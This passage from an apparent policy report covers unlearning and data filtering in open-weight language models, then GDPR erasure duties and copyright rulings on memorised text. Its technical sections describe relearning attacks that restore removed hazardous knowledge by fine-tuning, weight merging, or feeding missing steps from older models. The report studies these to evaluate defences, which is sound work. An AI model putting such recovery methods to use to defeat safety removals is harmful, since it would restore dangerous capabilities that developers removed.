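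Withdrawing the old file affects programs that would otherwise never change. Such a program fails the next time it tries to download the model, and somebody has to fix it. Banyongrakkul and colleagues could trace only a few cases to a model's retirement, and in those cases projects removed the model. When a model's developer updated it, projects mostly responded by replacing the model. Either response would end the accidental exposure.

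A programmer may also fix the problem by pointing the code at a mirror. Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 without replacing it with a cleaned version. Two re-uploaded copies accounted for 3.5 per cent of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models posted in the year to August 2025, compared with 2.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model. A developer with an unlearned version ready can put it at the old address before withdrawing the original, so that programs without a pinned version keep working and their programmers have no reason to look for a mirror.

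## What unlearning can do for later base models

Most developers of popular open-weight models eventually publish another base model, a pretrained model from which they and others make further versions. Nobody outside the company has a copy before release, so if the developer removes X by then, outsiders have no original of the new model to run, merge or compare. How much this achieves depends on where the new weights come from and whether an older public model that still contains X can be used for the same purpose.

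### Four kinds of successor

The cheapest successor to produce is the public checkpoint with X unlearned. But the original checkpoint, which is equally capable and still has X, remains public, and the weights of the two can often be merged.

A developer can instead continue training from the public checkpoint, perhaps on newer text or harder coding problems, and unlearn X along the way. No public model then has both X and the new skills. But because the new model was trained from the old one's weights, someone might be able to combine X and the new skills by merging the two models. The longer the extra training lasts, the less likely merging is to work.

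Developers already use distillation to turn large models into smaller, cheaper ones, by training a new network (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher is the public model with X unlearned, the student will rarely be better than the original, so people who want X lose little by using that instead. If the teacher is a stronger, unpublished model with X unlearned, there may be no equally capable public model that still has X. A student that starts from random weights should also be hard to merge with the original public model.

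The most expensive option is for the developer to filter X out of the training data and pretrain a new model on the rest. No version with X becomes public unless the developer publishes one, and merging should again be hard.

| Successor | Public version with X at the same level? | Can the old weights be merged in? |
|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint, unlearned | Yes, the original | Usually |
| Further training from the public checkpoint, with unlearning | No, only a weaker one | Possibly, if the further training was modest |
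| Fresh network taught by an unlearned model | Yes if the teacher came from the public model, otherwise perhaps not | Probably not |
| New pretraining on filtered data | No | Probably not |

The middle column covers only this developer's own models. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model with X, people who want X can use that one.

### What the old file can still do

People can fine-tune an old public checkpoint, but this doesn't give it the abilities that come from a new and larger pretraining run. The developer may keep a version of the new model that has the unwanted capability on its own servers, or may never train one, so no such version need become public. This is the best reply to the argument that removal has lost its point, and it also changes which unlearning methods are worth developing. Making relearning harder achieves little while the original is free to download,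 but when no original at the same level is public, relearning may be the easiest way left to get the capability, and each improvement in resistance helps.

The reply works only if the old model is a poor substitute for the new one. For reciting the novel, the old model is good enough. Llama 3.1 70B will be able to recite the first Harry Potter book as well in ten years as it can today, and a more capable model would add nothing to the text.

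The private record is also as easy to read from an old model as from a new one, but it can go out of date. If the person moves house, the old model still has the old address, while a model trained on a later web crawl may have the new one. Removing the record from later models can therefore protect facts that the old model never contained.

Hazardous knowledge depends far more on general ability. Suppose a technical project has 20 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. An old model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the project about 1 per cent of the time. A new model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes it 36 per cent of the time. Now suppose that five of the steps need X, and that the new model without X gets each of those right only 30 per cent of the time. Its success rate falls to about 0.1 per cent, so the old model is more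 useful, though it still almost always fails. Real users can check their work and try again, so the true differences would be smaller.

Even a very capable model may not be able to work out everything its developer removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this from models that learn patterns in proteins rather than in text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained 99 per cent as much from greater size as the unfiltered ones for non-viral proteins, but only about 36 per cent as much for viral proteins (margin of error 13 to 60 per cent). Greater size made up for some of the missing data but probably not most of it.

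The reply is weaker if the old model was already very capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A later model has little room to improve on that test, but it could still be much more useful in a long project. So a developer who weighs marginal risk should compare the new model with the best public model that has X, whoever made it.

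### Unlearning a finished model before its release

The simplest plan for a new base model is to train it on everything, unlearn the unwanted knowledge and publish only the unlearned version. Outsiders can't download the original, but they can still try relearning, which most unlearning methods have resisted poorly.

The best-known result is now two years old. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to know whether these methods erase facts or hide them. In one test they made Llama 3 8B unlearn the years of major twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on the correct years for four-fifths of the events and asked about the rest. The year of one event doesn't give away the year of another, so any improvement on the remaining fifth had to come from what the weights still held. They ran similar tests with general-knowledge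 questions and with a version of WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. But on questions with four possible answers, even a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of about 33 per cent if the original model got 75 per cent right.

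Invented birthdays gave a different result. They couldn't have been in the pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods then had recovery rates below 35 per cent, which is close to guessing. Facts from pretraining seem to be much harder to remove than facts added afterwards, and a developer who wants to clean a base model has to remove facts from pretraining.

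Later work has not overturned this. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still gives the 88 per cent figure as evidence that leading methods leave the knowledge in the weights. If a developer unlearns a model this way before release, the model will keep X from people who only ask it questions, and there will be no public original to use instead, but this won't stop somebody who knows how to fine-tune.

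### Teaching a fresh network

Much of the hidden knowledge seems not to carry over in distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a model of the same design on English alone, to represent perfect filtering. They then taught two students, the bilingual model and a new network with random weights, to imitate the English-only model.

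Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as their teacher, so both would have passed a behavioural test. But when the researchers trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the fresh student was about as slow as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual student's weights still held knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

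Developers who need to remove something usually don't have a perfectly filtered teacher, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers unlearned by ordinary approximate methods. The fresh students again resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a filtered model. The quality of the teacher mattered. In one version, where the model had to forget multiplication and division, the weakest teacher still got 6.8 per cent of those problems right and only 62 per cent of the additions and subtractions it was supposed to keep. Its student improved on it less than the other students improved on their teachers.

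Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

The student starts as the unlearned model when α is 0 and as a fresh network when α and β are both 1. It then learns from the unlearned model, its teacher, until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on what it should keep. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took more compute to repair. Siddiqui and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they added noise to image classifiers.

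At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining with perfect filtering did, and it used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing, a modest saving. Its larger advantage is that it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a judgement about every document. This could help with hazardous knowledge, since a developer has examples of it but no complete list. Damaging the old model only partially may be a drawback for open weights, because the student keeps some of that model's structure and might be easier to merge with a public original than a fresh network would be. Lee and colleagues tested resistance to relearning but did not test merging.

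The results were less impressive on a real model, Google's open-weight Gemma-2-2B. The method again slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88 per cent. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining did.

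*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal essay by the paper's lead author, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that networks don't store abilities in separate pieces, so removing an ability robustly means rebuilding much of the structure around it, which should be expected to take substantial compute. That would explain the relearning results well. But experiments on a handful of methods can't show that every method must fail, and Xu and colleagues did find one case that looked like lasting erasure. The essay's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the stronger claim, is that a developer who already plans to distil a model can unlearn X first with little extra compute.

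### Leaving X out of pretraining

A model that never learned about a subject has no knowledge of it to suppress. The largest open test of this idea for hazardous knowledge is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dangerous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter used only the keywords and removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

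The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but did not have this effect on the filtered models. Many users fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons and could bring the dangerous knowledge back without noticing.

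O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run several thousand. They expect finding good training material to be harder. WMDP, whose texts they used, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require scarcer expertise. Their models were far less capable than the leading ones of the same size, and their questions measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project.

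Filtering can also work on parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid medical words and phrases from the model during training. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text no better than an unfiltered model would if trained with a 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. These factors measure only how far behind the filtered model starts. Catching up took roughly nine times as much medical text after filtering words and phrases as after removing whole documents.

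Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data, up to a fifth of all the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's error on some of the removed documents. This is the simplest form of approximate unlearning, applied during training instead of afterwards. For comparison, they trained one model on filtered data and then applied RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to unwanted topics. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

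| Parameters | Documents filtered | Phrases filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with unlearning during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, unlearning during training made the model about 20 times as resistant as filtering alone, while using the same amount of unlearning data after training barely helped. The advantage also grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. The test may understate the protection, since a model can learn to predict the wording of medical articles before it can answer medical questions, and the suppressed model still scored below the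 filtered one on questions at the end of the experiment. Unlearning during training slightly reduced the model's general knowledge and had a slightly larger effect on its knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Filtering suits some kinds of X better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole scientific field has worked better than filtering out a narrow topic. They leave open whether filtering can limit a harmful ability, such as attacking computer systems, that is closely tied to a useful one, such as defending them.

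### Keeping X in a removable part

A developer may want the dangerous knowledge for its own researchers or for customers it has vetted, and filtering the training data removes it for them too. Some newer methods put that knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can cut out before publication. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during pretraining by steering what the model learns about a chosen subject into designated parameters. In tests with a second language and with biology articles from Wikipedia, deleting those parameters gave a better balance than filtering between forgetting the subject and keeping other knowledge. The resulting model also resisted relearning the subject, though the training used computing power less efficiently.

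*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. During further training, hazardous texts update only a reserved group of experts and the router. Harmless texts pass only through the other experts, which learn to work without the reserved ones and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they held. The developer can then remove the reserved group.

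If the starting model is already public, anyone can get the complete version, so surgically removing X achieves no more than other unlearning. Before a first release, it gives the developer two models from one training run, and the developer only has to release the one without X. The developer then has to guard the complete version, because a theft or leak would give outsiders the new model with X and all its latest abilities.

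### What developers say they filter

Filtering is already common in published models, at least in a basic form. Rathi and Radford say most leading companies use it for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Maiwald and colleagues list Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the models with filtered training data. They also list two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out large groups of viral genomes or proteins. Neither paper names a developer that unlearned a major open-weight model before publishing it.

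Developers' statements about filtering their training data are hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they tested the result. Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. They also cite a study in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss. A user therefore can't assume that a model lacks the targeted knowledge just because its developer reports filtering the data. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a new base model has less of it than the old one unless somebody tests both.

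### Supplying what the new model lacks

One objection is that X is still in the old public model, and often in public text, so people can bring it to the new one. Research supports the general point. Filtered models can use relevant text that a user supplies, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring lost knowledge can cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable data.

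This limit is serious, especially when it comes to the people who worry safety researchers most. Suppose someone in the 20-step example uses the old model for the five steps that need X and the new model for the other 15. The project then succeeds about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if the new model had X itself and 1 per cent with the old model alone. Removing X more than halves the chance of success, but the new model still makes the old one's knowledge much more useful.

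The objection assumes that the person knows what is missing. An expert may, but a novice often needs a model because they can't tell which question to ask or whether the old model's answer is right. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search engine can find the missing information, the person could have read it without the model's help. The new model may still explain it better, which is a reason to combine filtering with other safeguards. When the researchers added a safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics, the filtered models became worse at using supplied text, though a determined attacker could get past the combination.

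The objection hardly applies to the private record, because nobody who comes across the record by accident would first extract it from an old model and then give it to a new one. It hardly applies to the novel either, because anyone who can supply the text already has the book.

### Rehearsing on a public model

Unlearning a model whose original weights are public can also serve as practice for the next model. A developer who first tries a method on an unreleased base model has to judge the result alone or with a few trusted testers, and learns of any failure only after publication. With an old model, the developer can publish the unlearned checkpoint, invite people to try to recover what was removed, and use the method on the next model only if they fail. If the public original already answers questions on the subject well, a failed trial gives attackers little that they couldn't have got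 from the original.

O'Brien and colleagues have published models that researchers can use to test unlearning. Some were trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology, while others have the same design and much the same training but no filtering. A researcher can apply unlearning to the dangerous biology in an unfiltered model and check whether the model then relearns it as slowly as a filtered one learns it. Ordinary public models don't come with such a comparison, and without it researchers can't easily tell whether a model is slowly recovering a hidden fact or learning an erased one anew.

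Experiments meant to prepare for unlearning in a later base model need to use similar data and a similar model size. Judged only on invented birthdays, two of Deeb and Roger's methods would have looked nearly perfect, but the same methods failed on facts from pretraining. In Glarou and Jaggi's smaller models, waiting until late in pretraining to begin unlearning gave clearly better resistance. At 521 million parameters, unlearning from the beginning kept about 85 per cent of a late start's resistance and did less damage to other knowledge. A developer who chose a schedule by testing only the smallest model would have chosen the wrong one for a larger model.

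A developer shouldn't practise unlearning on fresh examples of dangerous material or on a real person's record, because comparing the public checkpoints from before and after unlearning could expose the forget set. Medicine or invented biographies are safer subjects, provided the biographies were in the pretraining data.

If the developer pretrains its next model from scratch, the old model's edited weights are of no use, but it can reuse the tests, keyword lists and classifiers. It can also remove every document that somebody has asked it to delete from the training data before the run begins. For a private record, this is the easiest and most thorough time to act, because the new model never learns from those documents. Copies elsewhere on the web can still end up in the training data, so the developer has to search for the person's details as well as the original page.

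## Duties under data-protection law

Cleaning the data for the next base model does not change the model that is already public. A person whose name, address and medical history are in that model may ask its developer to erase them under the GDPR. If the weights legally count as personal data, the developer may have to change the model as well as the training data.

### Whether weights are personal data

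The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The web page with the record is plainly personal data, and so is the copy in the training set. It is less clear whether the weights are personal data, because nobody can open the file and read an address in it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the request of the Irish data-protection authority. The EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that national authorities must decide case by case. A developer who claims anonymity has to show an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from the weights or get it by querying the model, even by accident. The authority must consider every means that the developer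 or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Anonymity is harder to establish for open-weight models. The EDPB notes that an unknown number of people can attack a public model with an unknown range of methods, so authorities may expect more testing. They should also consider what extra information an attacker could obtain, and at what cost. For an unlearned checkpoint, that information includes the original model, which is free. Comparing the two models can expose a removed record, so a developer who tests only the unlearned checkpoint could wrongly conclude that it is anonymous.

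The chance of extracting personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so one extractable record is enough to bring the whole model file under the GDPR. Removing one person's record would therefore rarely take a large language model outside the GDPR. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, considers in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

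Some authorities have taken the opposite view, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025). In 2024, the Hamburg authority argued that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations, and that the model learns only how likely tokens are to occur together. In 2023, the Danish authority compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregate results. On this view, a person could still have their record erased from the training set but could not demand any change to the weights.

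Nolte and colleagues reply that the format doesn't matter, since a JPEG file is also unreadable without software. They also distinguish models from statistical reports, since no one can type a name into a report and get that person's details. In an experiment, they edited GPT-J 6B, an older open-weight model, to change the US president's surname from Trump to Macron. The model gave the new answer to the original prompt but still answered "Trump" when they asked in a different way. The edit suggests that the weights hold facts about people, but it is poor evidence about a private record that a crawler picked up once, because a president's name occurs in countless documents.

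Both authorities took their positions before the EDPB issued its opinion, and the EDPB expects national authorities to take the utmost account of that opinion. A developer whose model completes the record when someone types in the person's name would be unwise to rely on the earlier positions.

### Finding the person in the model

CNIL accepts that developers cannot, in general, find everything a neural network has memorised about one individual. A developer that cannot find a person's data should let that person supply more information, such as prompts that make the model output the data. CNIL also recommends that developers of generative models prepare their own test prompts. They should check where an answer comes from, because changing the model would not help if a chatbot found the data through a web search.

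In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could use the difficulty of identifying people as a loophole to refuse requests. A person is in a good position if a simple prompt returns their address, but much worse off if only a technical attack would extract it, because neither they nor the developer may ever find out that the model contains it.

### What the developer must do

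The GDPR puts these duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. The developer is normally the controller for the original training and release.

Under Article 17(1), the controller must erase a person's data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. For example, the controller may have processed the data unlawfully, or the person may have objected and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. The right is not absolute, but this person has a fairly strong case because the GDPR generally prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. CNIL lists sensitive data held without such an exception as an example of data that a person can have erased.

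Two further provisions cover copies held by others. Under Article 17(2), if a controller has made the data public and must now erase them, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are processing them. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. Under Article 19, the controller must notify each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

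| Provision | What it means after many downloads |
|---|---|
| Article 17(1): erase | Remove the record from the training data and from every checkpoint the developer controls, including the original |
| Article 17(2): inform others | Post a notice and contact known mirrors, hosting companies and makers of derived models |
| Article 19: notify recipients | Write to customers and partners who received the weights; anonymous downloaders probably fall under the exception |

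Articles 17(2) and 19 require the developer to inform others, but not to retrieve their copies or prove that they deleted those copies. The developer is therefore not in breach merely because someone else still has a copy.

### Retraining, unlearning or filtering

CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to erase a person's data from a model. A developer can retrain periodically to handle several requests together. It normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. In the meantime, it can filter the model's outputs. After retraining, it must give its users the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. CNIL also considers it good practice to announce updates and encourage people who hold earlier versions to delete or replace them.

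The developer doesn't have to retrain if the burden would be out of proportion to the risk to the person. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that gives accurate information about public roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of somebody's claim, and its developer must in principle offer a solution. A leaked medical history is much closer to the insurance case, even if full retraining would cost too much.

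Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who take a stricter view and argue that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method has a proven guarantee. But sharding and replaying the training run can also give exact results if the developer prepared for them. The stricter view would leave little room for the balancing of interests that CNIL describes.

If retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends output filters, provided that the developer can show they are effective and that people can't get around them. It prefers filters that follow a general rule against revealing personal data rather than a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because a blacklist may help outsiders work out who is on it. The model's provider must make sure that somebody puts the filter in place.

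Approximate unlearning suits open weights better than a filter does, because it changes the file itself and people can run the weights without the filter. It is not one of CNIL's two main techniques, but CNIL allows other effective methods and warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse. Refusals would therefore be harder to justify if unlearning became less expensive. The developer would still need evidence that the method erases the record rather than hiding it, and Grasshoff and colleagues note that there is no standard way to verify this.

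CNIL's position has changed, so older summaries of it can mislead. The July 2024 version, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), told developers to consider retraining unless it was disproportionate. It did not offer filters as an alternative or advise developers to ask people who held earlier versions of a model to delete them. After a public consultation, CNIL said in *AI and GDPR* (2025) that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulties may sometimes justify refusing a request.

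Unlearning can also help a developer before anyone has a right to demand it. Developers often justify training on scraped data by claiming a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people in the data. The EDPB lists measures that may help this assessment come out in the developer's favour. One is letting people report personal data that a model has memorised, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try suitable unlearning techniques.

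### Reaching the people who have the old file

Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three ways of distributing a model:

- If the developer only offers it as a hosted service, it needs to update the model only on its own servers.
- If it gives the weights to selected customers, Article 19 applies. The developer can send them the new version and restrict them to it by contract.
- If it publishes the weights, Article 17(2) applies, and the developer has to take reasonable steps to inform the others.

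They consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model, and note that Meta's Llama models have more than a billion downloads. Repeat downloads inflate that figure, but the developer doesn't know who most of the holders are.

The developer can still reach many of the people who have the original weights by posting a notice on the model's page, without naming the person whose data is at issue, and by writing to the hosting companies, the known mirrors and the main repackaging groups. For shared datasets, CNIL recommends at least keeping a log of downloads. A similar log for weights would give the developer of a future model a list of people to notify, though it would miss everyone who used a mirror.

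Grasshoff and colleagues also suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does. They name bandwidth, weak enforcement and the growth of open-weight models as obstacles. Sending a 140-gigabyte model to 100,000 holders would mean transferring 14 million gigabytes. A file of weights also can't update itself, so the program that loads it would have to include the mechanism, and users could switch the mechanism off or choose another program. The program could instead check whether the developer has withdrawn a version and display a warning, which would require transferring much less data.

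Others have also derived models from the original without leaving enough information to trace them. Grasshoff and colleagues call these "models in the dark". A company in the chain typically knows only its immediate supplier and customers, so the developer's notice may never reach the makers of later versions.

### Whether unlearning is enough

A developer might publish an unlearned checkpoint and leave the original on its page for researchers who need to repeat earlier experiments. The GDPR allows exceptions where granting an erasure request would seriously impair scientific research. The developer could also argue that most users will get the unlearned version.

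This is a weak defence for a file that anyone can download. If the original contains the record, the developer still stores that record and discloses it again with each download. Before unlearning, the developer could argue that withdrawing the file would mean giving up its whole model. Once it has a clean replacement, it loses very little by withdrawing the original, so publishing the unlearned checkpoint weakens the case for keeping the original public. A restricted copy for named researchers would be easier to defend. Private back-ups raise a similar problem, and the EDPB reports that organisations have had difficulty deleting personal data from them.

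The developer's position is much better if it has withdrawn the original weights, including the copy in the page's history, and informed the people it can reasonably reach. It then no longer stores or supplies the record, and the law does not require it to recover every copy. The person may fairly complain that their address is still available because of the original release, but that doesn't show that the developer has handled the later erasure request badly.

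If the original training or release was unlawful, unlearning does not undo that. The EDPB says authorities can still impose a fine, or order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. They may consider remedies such as retraining when deciding what is proportionate, so effective unlearning could lead to a milder order.

Article 17(2) is meant for data that have spread through others, as happens when people keep redistributing the original weights. The developer can fairly argue that these people made their own decision and that it can't control them. But if it knows of an openly labelled mirror with millions of downloads, it could easily write to the uploader and the hosting company, and failing to do so would probably breach the duty. If the recipients ignore the message, the developer has still done what it reasonably could.

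A licence might give the developer more power over people who download the model. According to LexBlog, a legal commentary site, CNIL recommends that developers of open-source models consider restrictive licences and make sure that people can exercise their rights. A licence term requiring users to replace outdated versions would be useful, but the developer would have to include it from the start, because it probably couldn't impose the term later on people who downloaded the model under a more permissive licence.

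### The responsibility of other holders

Nolte and colleagues argue that if the weights contain personal data, downloading, storing, fine-tuning, uploading or sharing them is processing and requires a legal basis. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover a hobbyist who runs the model at home but probably not one who re-uploads it publicly.

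The EDPB similarly says that a company using somebody else's model must make sure its own processing is lawful, and can't simply rely on the developer. It should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and the check should be more thorough for riskier uses. A public notice that the original contains personal data and that a cleaned version exists would make it harder for the company to justify keeping the original. Without a cleaned version, the company might have to unlearn the record itself or give up the model to stop using weights that contain it.

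The person can also send an erasure request directly to a company that uses the model, but they may not know which companies do, and one company's compliance doesn't change anyone else's copy.

The EDPB considers that if unlearning made a model anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to running it, even if the original training had been unlawful. The developer would have to demonstrate that the model was anonymous. Anonymising one checkpoint would not change the status of the original, so anyone who kept using the original would still need a legal basis.

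The duties of sites that host models are less settled. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reports that on 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a hosting provider can be jointly responsible with advertisers for personal data in advertisements if it decisively influences the processing for its own purposes. Such a provider cannot use the liability exemption for neutral intermediaries to avoid its GDPR duties.

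The same reasoning is harder to apply to a site that ranks and promotes models, because its staff can read an advertisement but can't see a private record in a file of weights. The comparison is more persuasive if the developer has told the site which file contains personal data and the site continues to promote it.

### Decisions and possible changes

No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to address whether unlearning satisfies an erasure request when the original weights are public. The best-known European case against an AI developer concerned a hosted service, ChatGPT. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros over its management of the service, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The court had not published its reasoning when that article was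 written, so it was unclear whether the judges had rejected the finding of GDPR breaches or only the size of the fine.

Newer guidance focuses more on what developers do before training. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026, recommends that companies exclude websites that structurally contain certain kinds of personal data, filter what they collect and, where feasible, anonymise it or replace it with synthetic data. A developer that had taken these steps might never have trained on the medical history.

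The law may also change. *AI*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, describes a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council of the EU that would put AI companies' interests ahead of people's fundamental rights. This is an opponent's description, but a change in that direction would make it easier for developers to reject a person's objection, and with it a request for erasure.

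## Copyright, product liability and recall

Data-protection law is no help to a publisher whose novel is in the weights, or to somebody who gets hurt after following a model's advice. They have to rely on copyright or product liability, where a lot depends on when the harm happened and which checkpoint caused it. Suppose a developer publishes the original checkpoint in January 2027 and the unlearned one in January 2028. A claim could then concern:

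- harm in 2027, from the original
- harm in 2028 from a copy of the original, when the unlearned version is already available
- harm in 2028 from the unlearned version

### Whether weights can be a copy of a novel

A copyright owner controls the copying of a work and its release to the public. When a chatbot recites a chapter of a novel, the publisher can complain about that output. But people run open-weight models privately, so the publisher will never see most outputs and would much rather bring one claim about the weights themselves. If the weights contain a copy of the novel, anyone who hosts or downloads them is copying the novel. If they don't, the publisher has to base its claim on individual outputs or on the copying during training, which perhaps happened in another country.

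Two courts reached different results within a week in November 2025. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, against two companies in the OpenAI group. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of well-known German song lyrics in answer to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). In its view, neither the details of how memorisation works nor the model's representation of text as probabilities mattered. A work counts as copied if people can perceive it with technical aids, and here the aid was the chatbot. The judges inferred memorisation by comparing the lyrics with the outputs, since the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

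OpenAI relied on an EU exception for text and data mining. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data but not to the training itself.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Getty had withdrawn a key part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025), so much depended on the model file. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible and that models can memorise images. But Getty had not tried to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its works, and in Smith's view a file that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy.

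The High Court also noted that the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. The weights can't hold the whole collection, but they might hold a few items from it. For comparison, the first Harry Potter novel is only about half a megabyte of plain text.

Taylor Wessing concludes that the two courts' approaches are comparable and differ mostly in proof. If so, a publisher with evidence like Cooper and colleagues' near-perfect copy of that novel might win in London too. A developer could still contest the claim, because Smith also wrote in general terms that the model stores none of the works by the end of training.

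None of this is settled. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists that case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) gives 10 November 2026 as the date for Getty's hearing at the Court of Appeal. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, that appeal will leave some matters open. On 31 July 2026, the Munich court again treated memorisation as copying, this time in a case against the music generator Suno, but that judgment isn't final either.

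### What each view means for the novel

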